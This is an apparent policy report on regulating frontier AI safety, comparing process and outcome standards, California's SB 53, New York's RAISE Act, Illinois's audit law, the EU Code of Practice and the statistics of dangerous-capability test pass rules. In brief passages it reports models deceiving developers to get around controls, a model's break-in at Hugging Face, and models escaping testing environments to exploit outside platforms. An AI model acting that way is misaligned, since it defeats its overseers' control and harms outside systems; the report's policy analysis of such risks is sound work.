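A process standard tells a company what to do, such as test a model before release and record the results. An outcome standard describes what the company must achieve, such as a model that resists attempts to misuse it. This is a separate choice from the one between rules and principles, so there are four basic designs. The examples below are only illustrations:

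| Design | Example | Objections it eases | Objections that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed process rule | Run a named set of biology tests in the month before release | Uncertainty for small developers, because they know what to do | Outdated methods, box-ticking, doing only the minimum |
| Broad process principle | Test for dangerous capabilities using adequate methods | Young science, outdated methods | Paperwork, because a company can test well and ignore the results |
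| Detailed outcome rule | Block 99% of harmful requests in a named test | Paperwork, because only the result counts | Young science, gaming the test |
| Broad outcome principle | Keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level | Outdated methods, doing only the minimum | High costs and uncertainty, because experts must judge each case |

Process standards are easier to certify, because an auditor can check the records without deciding whether a model is safe. But a company can comply fully with them and still release a dangerous model. ARI criticizes existing laws for leaving this gap open.

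An outcome standard would close the gap, but a good one is hard to write. For OpenAI's Astra, it would have to specify what refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests was high enough. That depends on how many attackers try, how often they can retry and how much damage a single success would do. The rate also means little unless every company tests against equally difficult attacks.

For now, the most workable approach seems to be to combine detailed rules for reporting and record-keeping with a general duty to test well and a broad requirement to keep risk acceptable. Outsiders would be able to challenge the company's reasoning. This would answer the objections about young science and outdated methods fairly well, but it would be expensive both to enforce and for any developer that can't afford a large compliance team.

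### Would standards entrench the biggest companies?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. Axios notes that startups and open-source developers, who let others download their models, would find it much harder. Critics fear that safety rules could end up protecting the largest companies from competition. This concern is greater because those companies are among the strongest supporters of regulation, and because *Frontier AI Regulation* had several authors who worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

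A standard's thresholds would determine how many smaller developers it affects. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases* reports that Anthropic's proposal covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or made by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The EU's AI Act uses the same computing figure to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a figure ten times higher.

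Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would all easily exceed the financial thresholds. For startups, the computing threshold matters more, and it isn't especially high. A well-run Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second in training, so a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, before staff, data and failed experiments. A well-funded startup could afford this long before it had $500 million in revenue.

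So the word "or" in the reported thresholds matters. If passing any one of them brings a developer under the standard, it would reach some companies that are tiny compared with Google. If a developer has to pass both the computing threshold and a financial one, those companies would be exempt, however capable their models.

Axios gives no estimate of what compliance would cost. Whether compliance entrenches large companies depends less on the total cost than on how much of it is fixed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that biology experts, documentation and an outside audit cost $5 million per model. That is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but more than a third of what the startup above spent on its training run. Other costs, such as the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring, grow with the amount of work, so they don't favor large companies in the same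 way.

A common standard could save small developers money in some ways. Today a startup that wants a serious safety framework has to invent its own thresholds and tests or copy someone else's. A public standard with free tests would spare it some of that work. Anderljung and colleagues also argue that most of the burden would fall on the few companies that train frontier models, which would make it easier for smaller companies to build products on those models with confidence.

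Who bears the cost also depends on how strict the standard is. A standard that requires only what the large companies already do costs them almost nothing but adds an expense for newcomers. A stricter one would cost the large companies something too. Companies that want to keep competitors out would therefore have reason to prefer a modest standard with a lot of paperwork.

Exempting smaller models answers the objection for most startups, because most don't train anything close to the frontier. The exemption works less well for open-source developers above the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues want companies to be able to withdraw a model quickly if it turns out to be dangerous, for example by not open-sourcing it until doing so appears sufficiently safe. A developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, however much it spends on compliance. The rule may still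 be justified, since the harm would be the same whoever released the model. But it would limit competition from open models at the top of the market, which is part of what the critics fear.

An exemption also becomes riskier over time. Computing power is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, and better training methods reduce how much a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting a Meta model to try to recreate ChatGPT, though later research suggested that such copies fall short of the original. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, regulators will have to lower the threshold and cover more small companies, or leave some dangerous models exempt.

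As a partial solution, Schuett and colleagues describe using the computing threshold only as a first filter. Every developer above it has to assess its model's risks, and the results determine whether the developer has further obligations. A startup with a harmless model would pay for an assessment but not for strict safeguards. This greatly weakens the entrenchment argument if the assessment is cheap.

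Broad principles could undo some of that benefit. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers, being few and rich, can cope with uncertain rules. That assumption holds for Google, but much less for a startup that has just crossed a $14 million threshold. Small developers might do better with a short list of precise duties, even if regulators hold the largest companies to a more demanding principle.

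### The facts in dispute

The choice of whether to have a common standard, and which kind, depends on several facts that people on the two sides see differently:

- **How much a careful company loses by acting alone.** Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation of this cost, while OpenAI released Astra within four weeks of announcing a slowdown. If delays are usually that short, competition is a weaker argument for common rules than Kaplan suggests. If safeguards for stronger models take many months, it becomes much stronger.
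- **Whether tests can tell dangerous models from safe ones.** Detailed outcome rules need tests that can. A rule that treats uncertain cases as dangerous can manage with worse ones, but becomes very expensive if nearly every new model is uncertain.
- **Whether officials can judge a company's safety case.** The argument for starting with principles assumes that they can, or that they can find independent experts who will. If they can't, a principle leaves the company in charge of its own rules.
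- **How much of the compliance cost is fixed.** Trial audits of developers of different sizes would give a better answer than either side's predictions.
- **How quickly dangerous models become cheap to train.** If they stay expensive, a standard can cover a handful of rich companies and leave everyone else alone. Anderljung and colleagues say that if millions of people could build such models, governments might do better to concentrate on regulating their use and defending against attacks.

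## Which commitments has the law already made binding?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that cover frontier developers' safety frameworks. Each of the three American laws requires a company to publish a framework and lets the state fine the company for breaking it, but the company still decides what to promise. The EU also requires developers to reduce the risks.

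### How SB 53 makes a framework enforceable

California passed SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and that SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

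The central duty in *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, is that a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. At the chip prices used earlier for the 10^25 threshold, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million.

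The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks from models it uses only internally. The company must address catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people.

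If a company's framework promises biological tests before every release and the company skips them, California's Attorney General can now sue it for up to $1 million per violation. Before 2026, the company risked only bad publicity. California law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the company follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. By the time the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part in them.

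But the company can still change the promise. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A rewrite like Anthropic's in February 2026 would be legal as long as the company explained it.

The penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. In 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its own deadline. Under SB 53 a lapse like that could be a violation, though the fine would presumably be small because it depends on severity. The same delay would not have broken a promise to test "regularly".

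It is also sometimes unclear which promises are binding. OpenAI now has both a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework. The Act defines a framework broadly, as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so the Attorney General could argue that the definition covers both. A company would prefer to be bound only by the one that promises less.

### Four legal regimes compared

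| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs a framework | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Companies that sign the Code and have a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
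| What it must contain | The company's approach to ten topics | The same topics, "in detail" | The same topics as California | Risk tiers, criteria for acceptable risk, safeguards, forecasts and responsibilities |
| Must it be adequate? | No, only published and followed | No, only published and followed | No, only published and followed | Yes, but the company proposes the criteria |
| Outside checks | Company discloses any it uses | Company discloses any it uses | Annual independent audit of compliance | Independent evaluation of models, with exceptions |
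| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start of main duties | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later |

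The penalties in all three states have an odd gap. Developers that pass the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must still publish basic reports on new models and report critical incidents, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers. A startup with billions in investment and little revenue could train a frontier model without being required to have a framework, and it would face no fine under these provisions for hiding an incident.

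### New York dropped a stricter rule

New York's original law came closer to an adequacy requirement. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) summarizes the version enacted in December 2025 as prohibiting deployments that pose risks of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement on March 27, 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

The replacement follows California's law closely, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks that the two states require as identical. The wording differs slightly, however. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the replacement, requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. New York could use this wording to challenge a vague framework.

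New York has also given the job to a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, and the large developers pay for that office. The office can write rules to implement the law, and can consider requiring companies to report or publish more, for example after a critical incident. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also let the Attorney General make rules, but in the final version the Department of Technology only recommends changes for the legislature to make.

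### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois became the third state to pass such a law on July 6, 2026, and the first to require an outside audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From January 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the arrangement:

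- The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience of working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and restrict copying and note-taking.
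- The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
- The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

Even the state is entitled only to the redacted report. The company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of material it removed, as far as it safely can, but officials can't easily check whether a redaction hides an embarrassing result.

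Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from transparency to verification. This is true of compliance, since an Illinois auditor could discover that a company skipped a biological test it had promised or left a bad result out of its published summary. But if a company promises an easy test in its framework and runs it properly, the auditor can report full compliance.

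Illinois has also made its audit requirement harder for a weaker federal law to displace. The state will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if those rules include audits at least as strict. This condition wouldn't protect the Illinois law if Congress overrode it outright.

### Europe asks whether the risk is acceptable

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act gives few details on how to do this, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to supply them. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025.

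Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, while other companies must show that they have found another adequate way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company defines tiers of risk, explains which level of risk it considers acceptable, describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when its models will reach the next tier. It gives this framework to the EU's AI Office, and must publish a summary if that is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, but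 the chapter still requires it, as a signatory, to consider harmful manipulation.

Under the chapter's most demanding rule, a signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. At least once a year, it must also review whether it followed its framework and whether the framework is still adequate. None of the three American laws makes release depend on acceptable risk. They require large developers to review their frameworks every year and update them "as appropriate", but don't specify that the review must cover adequacy. Only Illinois also requires a yearly check of whether the company followed its framework.

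The company proposes its own criteria, so this is still far from a common threshold, but it has to defend them to a regulator. If the AI Office thinks a company has set the acceptable level of risk too high, it can challenge the company under the Act's general duty to reduce systemic risks. California can't do this under SB 53 as long as the company has followed its framework.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have looked for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could become important if there are too few competent evaluators.

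Europe's fines are also much larger. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $300 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 1% of the estimated cost of training a model at the state's computing threshold. California could punish several violations at once, but even ten maximum fines would cost a large developer less than a short delay to an important model.

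### What "trust but verify" means in practice

Newsom's veto led to an expert working group, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a later report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains how SB 53 applies that principle. It starts from the problem that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act before they have enough evidence, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for it.

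SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise. In return, companies disclose what they do and what they find, and public bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use the results to write better rules.

The Act relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical incidents and, usually every three months, summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The Act also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General or federal authorities. But much of what officials receive is the company's own account, and the Act doesn't give them a right to inspect test records, run their own tests or send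 in an auditor.

Singer and colleagues identify several choices that California must get right as it implements the law. The law's wording shows why each is difficult.

The Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, because any computing threshold will become outdated. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. A threshold based on the number of computing operations does fairly well on the first criterion. A measure of dangerous capabilities might identify the right models more accurately, but a company might not know whether the law applied until it had trained the model.

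SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed a framework must be, so a company could cover all ten topics in a few pages of generalities. The state might argue that such a document doesn't "describe" the company's approach. If California accepts vague frameworks at the start, companies that write precise ones will take on more legal risk than their competitors for no benefit. Outsiders will also learn less, since nobody can check a vague promise against the records.

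SB 53 sets a high bar for which incidents companies must report. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count as critical incidents only if they lead to death or injury. A company must also report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows how much California's definition of a reportable incident could miss. There is no sign that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion. OpenAI might have had to report the break-in under the rule on deception, depending on exactly what its model did. It's strange that one of the most informative safety failures of the year might not have had to be reported. Singer and colleagues say California needs to make sure the government receives enough information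 about serious incidents. That would probably require changing the definition, because officials can't count on receiving reports that companies don't have to send.

They also want California to strengthen the field of organizations that evaluate AI systems, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. SB 53 requires a company to say how it uses outside assessors, but a company could apparently comply by saying it uses none. Two newer California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with auditors' qualifications, but Moses notes that neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

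### Enforcement so far

By December 2026, California was the only one of the three states that could have punished a company for breaking its own framework, because the equivalent duties in New York and Illinois had not begun. It is unclear whether California's Attorney General has opened any cases. In Europe, the Commission had gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only four months earlier.

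The public may learn little even if companies report problems. California exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and covered whistleblower reports from its public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but only with anonymized and aggregated information. Because the law covers only a few companies, officials may struggle to give useful detail without revealing which company they mean.

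Enforcing a company's own rules also requires deciding what they mean. ARI says that developers have "allegedly reinterpreted self-set safety requirements". OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model would be a good test. OpenAI paused some work on Astra and continued other work under new controls. To win a case, the Attorney General might have to convince a court that "halt" required more than that, based on a document that OpenAI wrote and probably understands better than anyone else.

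State laws may not last long enough to settle such questions. Moses reports that a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency.

### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that frontier developers should have:

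1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee all this and receive reports from the company's teams and the auditors.

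The accord is more ambitious than the Illinois law in one respect. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company complied with the statute and its own framework, while the accord's auditor is supposed to check whether the controls work, which is closer to judging their adequacy. The accord also covers Nvidia, whose framework had no capability thresholds when METR compared companies' frameworks.

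But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and nothing happens to a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Still, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credits the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

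State law could still give the accord some force. If a company wrote the four layers into its published framework, California could fine it for not following them. A large developer that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor could also be fined for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. A signatory can avoid the first kind of fine by leaving the accord out of its framework, so it will be informative to see which companies include it.

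### Does a framework have to be good enough?

ARI's complaint that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate is accurate for the three American states, but too broad if it includes Europe. Of the state laws, SB 53 comes closest, because it requires companies to describe how they review the "adequacy of mitigations" before release. A company has to explain its review and carry it out, but its safeguards don't have to be adequate in anyone else's judgment. California's legislators acknowledged this when they wrote that they intended to create more transparency, and that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

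The gap matters most when a company follows its own safety framework. If the framework's biological tests are so easy that every model passes, the company could run them on time, publish the results and release a model that then helps someone carry out an attack. It may still have complied with SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred the original RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards and told companies not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that rule, the state could have asked whether the tests were adequate.

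The victims could still sue. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, including ordinary negligence law, so a court might find that the company was careless even though it followed its framework. This answers part of ARI's criticism, but a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and even a large company might be unable to pay the damages for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people.

Defenders of SB 53 reply that the evidence has to come first. They have a good case against detailed standards, because biological tests are still too inconclusive to write into law. Singer and colleagues think companies' disclosures and a stronger system for checking them will help policymakers make better decisions later.

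The reply is weaker against a general duty to take reasonable care, which doesn't need a fixed threshold and which courts already apply to technologies they don't fully understand. That duty would leave companies less certain about what they must do, and an expert regulator would probably judge them better than a court could. But the original RAISE Act shows that a legislature can write an adequacy rule without first settling the science.

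Waiting for evidence also makes sense only if the law collects the right evidence. SB 53 will produce many summaries of companies' own assessments, but few of the test records needed to check them. Its narrow definition of an incident could exclude the near misses that regulators would most like to study. It also doesn't specify what evidence would justify stricter rules. The Department of Technology's annual review covers only the definitions of who is subject to the law.

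In 2025, ARI made a related criticism, that SB 53 was too hard to update. It wanted federal agencies to be able to start a formal process for setting standards, based on companies' best existing practices, and to enforce them. Officials could then act on new evidence without waiting for legislators to pass another law.

California has since moved toward ARI's position. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent checks and emergency shutdowns. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the recommendations, which appeared on November 18. Under them, the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards, and independent testing would be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown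 in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors.

The governor's office justified this partly by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. In a sense, California waited for evidence before acting, though it acted before the first annual incident report under SB 53 was due, and several of the best-known incidents became public because the companies chose to disclose them. The recommendations also include a shutdown power, two years after Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required companies to be able to shut their models down.

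None of this is binding yet. Moses explains that new California laws ordinarily take effect the following January, unless two-thirds of legislators agree to treat a bill as urgent or the state uses a faster route such as the budget or emergency powers. A bill passed in the usual way in 2027 would therefore take effect in January 2028, the same month the first Illinois audits become compulsory.

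## Are dangerous-capability tests good enough to standardize?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills before Congress would each create a regulator in the US Commerce Department to set up an evaluation regime for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The state laws passed so far don't depend much on the quality of the tests, because a company only has to run the ones it promised. A regulator that can stop a release has to know which tests count, how to run them and which results mean a model is too dangerous. For now, the evidence supports common rules for running and reporting tests much better than a fixed list of tests with a pass mark.

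### What a testing standard has to settle

A standard for biological tests, for example, would have to settle nine things:

1. The harm scenario, meaning who might cause the harm and which step the model would help with. A novice who needs laboratory advice calls for a different test from an expert who wants to design something new.
2. The tasks, including their subject, difficulty and format.
3. How hard the testers try to draw out the model's ability, through better instructions, tools or more computing power. Specialists call this elicitation.
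4. Whether the safeguards are off. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will get a low score even if it knows the answers.
5. The sample size, meaning the number of tasks and how many times the model attempts each.
6. The human comparison. A score of 40% means one thing if experts get 20% and another if they get 90%.
7. The secrecy of the tasks, because a model that saw the answers in training will score too high.
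8. The pass rule, including what to do when the result is uncertain.
9. The report, so that outsiders can tell how the testers handled the other eight.

Two documents cover most of this list. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance to outside testers. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US and UK.

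| What to settle | International Network's guidance | STREAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm scenario | Define the purpose of the test and exactly what it measures | Explain the threat the test is relevant to |
| Tasks | Check their content, quality and difficulty | Describe the format and grading, and give an example |
| Elicitation | Try different settings on separate tasks and record every change | Describe the techniques in enough detail |
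| Safeguards | Record whether they are on or off, and justify the choice | State which were active |
| Sample size | Calculate how many tasks are needed, where possible | Give the number of tasks and runs, and the uncertainty |
| Human comparison | Use a sound baseline where one would help | Describe the people and their scores, or explain why there are none |
| Secrecy | Consider keeping questions or answers private | Show sensitive details to an independent third party instead |
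| Pass rule | Not covered | State which results would show that the model has or lacks the ability |
| Report | Keep full logs, versions and settings | All 28 criteria |

The largest gap is the lack of a standard rule for what counts as a pass. The International Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results. A company following STREAM has to state its own rule, but that rule can be as lenient as the company likes. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM concerns the quality of the reporting, not of the test.

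Both documents are also narrow. The International Network's guidance covers automated tests, in which a program or another AI model grades the answers. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents that carry out long tasks with tools, and uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. These are some of the most useful methods for judging cyber and biological risks.

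The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has several drafts that overlap with these. CAISI released the most relevant one, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it contains voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting automated tests, and CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of tests later. The International Network built its own guidance partly on this draft. An earlier draft, listed in the *Guidelines* (2024) of CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, covers how developers should manage the risk of deliberate misuse.

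ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for managing AI, is a management-system standard. Ziosi and colleagues explain that such standards govern how an organization runs its processes. A company could be certified for following an orderly process even if the biology test it produces is useless. ISO and IEC also have a standard for managing AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, but Ziosi and colleagues say that such standards predate general-purpose AI and are often abstract.

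Europe's Code of Practice comes closer to a rule about test quality. As the International Network notes, an appendix to the Code requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, a result must be sound under the test conditions and hold outside them, and other people must be able to reproduce it. The Code leaves companies to find tests that meet these requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for the AI Act, but they have concentrated on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than on the dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models.

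The Frontier Model Forum's papers on thresholds and biological tests mostly give companies a shared vocabulary. Three of the Forum's members now want something more formal. OpenAI announced on September 9, 2026, that it would work with other developers on voluntary standards to complement mandatory rules (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It wanted to start with monitoring models for misbehavior, so the first standard might not cover dangerous-capability tests.

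The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027. Li Jia (2026), summarizing that report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, gives the body's planned name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body would support outside testing of models before release and set criteria for which ones need evaluation, but its founders hadn't decided whether it should run tests itself.

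OpenAI has since proposed that all developers show their safeguards work before they take AI past certain limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the first check.

### How a pass rule can change the result

Suppose a standard treats a model as dangerous if it can solve at least 50% of a certain kind of task. Testers give the model 100 of these tasks, and it solves 42. A model "passes" if the test clears it.

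The model might have done better or worse on a different 100 tasks of the same kind. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. The usual approximation is the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.42 and n = 100, the margin is almost 10 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 32% to 52%.

With a score of 42%, the model passes if the standard compares only the score with the 50% threshold, but fails if it compares the upper end of the interval. If the model had instead solved 168 of 400 tasks, its score would still be 42%, but the interval would shrink to about 37% to 47% and the model would pass either way.

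The two rules make different mistakes. The next table shows how often each would misjudge two imaginary models, one that can really solve 55% of such tasks and one that can really solve 42%:

| | Rule counts the score | Rule counts the upper end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% model wrongly passes, 100 tasks | 13% of the time | 0.2% |
| 55% model wrongly passes, 400 tasks | 2% | Almost never |
| 42% model wrongly fails, 100 tasks | 6.5% | 62% |
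| 42% model wrongly fails, 400 tasks | Less than 0.1% | 10% |

With 100 tasks, the stricter rule catches nearly every dangerous model but also stops most models like the one that scored 42%. Unlike the looser rule, it gives the developer a reason to pay for a bigger test, since a model that scores 42% needs about 150 tasks to pass.

Real tests can be much smaller than this. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). If a model answered half of them correctly, the interval would run from about 33% to 67%.

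Running the same 100 tasks four times gives a better estimate of how a model does on those tasks, but the standard is about all tasks of that kind, so it isn't equivalent to running 400 different tasks. In February 2026, NIST warned in its report NIST AI 800-3 that some common statistical methods for AI tests produce invalid estimates of uncertainty. The report uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a better method, which also estimates each question's difficulty. A testing standard could adopt such methods now, because they don't depend on which tasks the testers choose.

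A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. The whole interval can be too low if the testers use the model badly, or too high if the model was trained on the answers.

### Scores depend on how hard the testers try

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, has measured how much scores rise when models get more computing power for each task. It counts computing power in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. One test was a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

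AISI also estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best models it tested, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set took 12 hours when AISI described it earlier in 2026. Even so, the token limit has a large effect on the result, and many test reports barely mention it.

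On two public sets of software engineering tasks, using ten times as many tokens raised performance by about 25%. AISI doesn't make clear whether that means 25 percentage points or a quarter of the original score. Either increase would take the model in the worked example from 42% to above the 50% threshold. For that model, the number of tokens could matter more than whether the testers used 100 tasks or 400.

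Extra computing power doesn't always improve results. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. AISI thinks extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. This suggests that it may matter less for written biology questions than for cyberattacks, though this needs to be tested.

Computing power is only one part of elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR that, on some tasks for AI agents, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between versions of a model. If the same is true of dangerous-capability tests, a company that tests a strong model poorly could get a lower score than a rival that tests a weaker model well, and a standard that ignored elicitation would reward the poor testing.

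Even the answer format can change whether a model passes a dangerous-capability test. In 2025 OpenAI tested o1 and o3 on a set of virology troubleshooting questions where they had to pick one correct answer, and both scored 59%. Reed and colleagues report that when SecureBio, which developed the test, required the models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Only this harder version showed that o3 was better. If scoring above 50% counted as failing, o3 would have failed the first version and passed the second.

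The International Network warns that requiring every company to use the same instructions, tools and token limit could make a test less informative, because instructions that suit one model may work badly on another. It recommends always scoring answers the same way, but letting testers vary how they obtain them if the goal is to find out what a model can do.

Testers who tune their methods on the same tasks they use for the final score may find settings that happen to work only on those tasks, which would make the score misleading. The International Network therefore suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final result. A test with 100 tasks would then have only 20 to 30 for the score. With 25 tasks and a score of 42%, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points, compared with 10 if all 100 tasks were scored. A rigorous standard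 would need many more tasks than a calculation that ignores tuning suggests, although the International Network notes that large sets need a smaller share for tuning.

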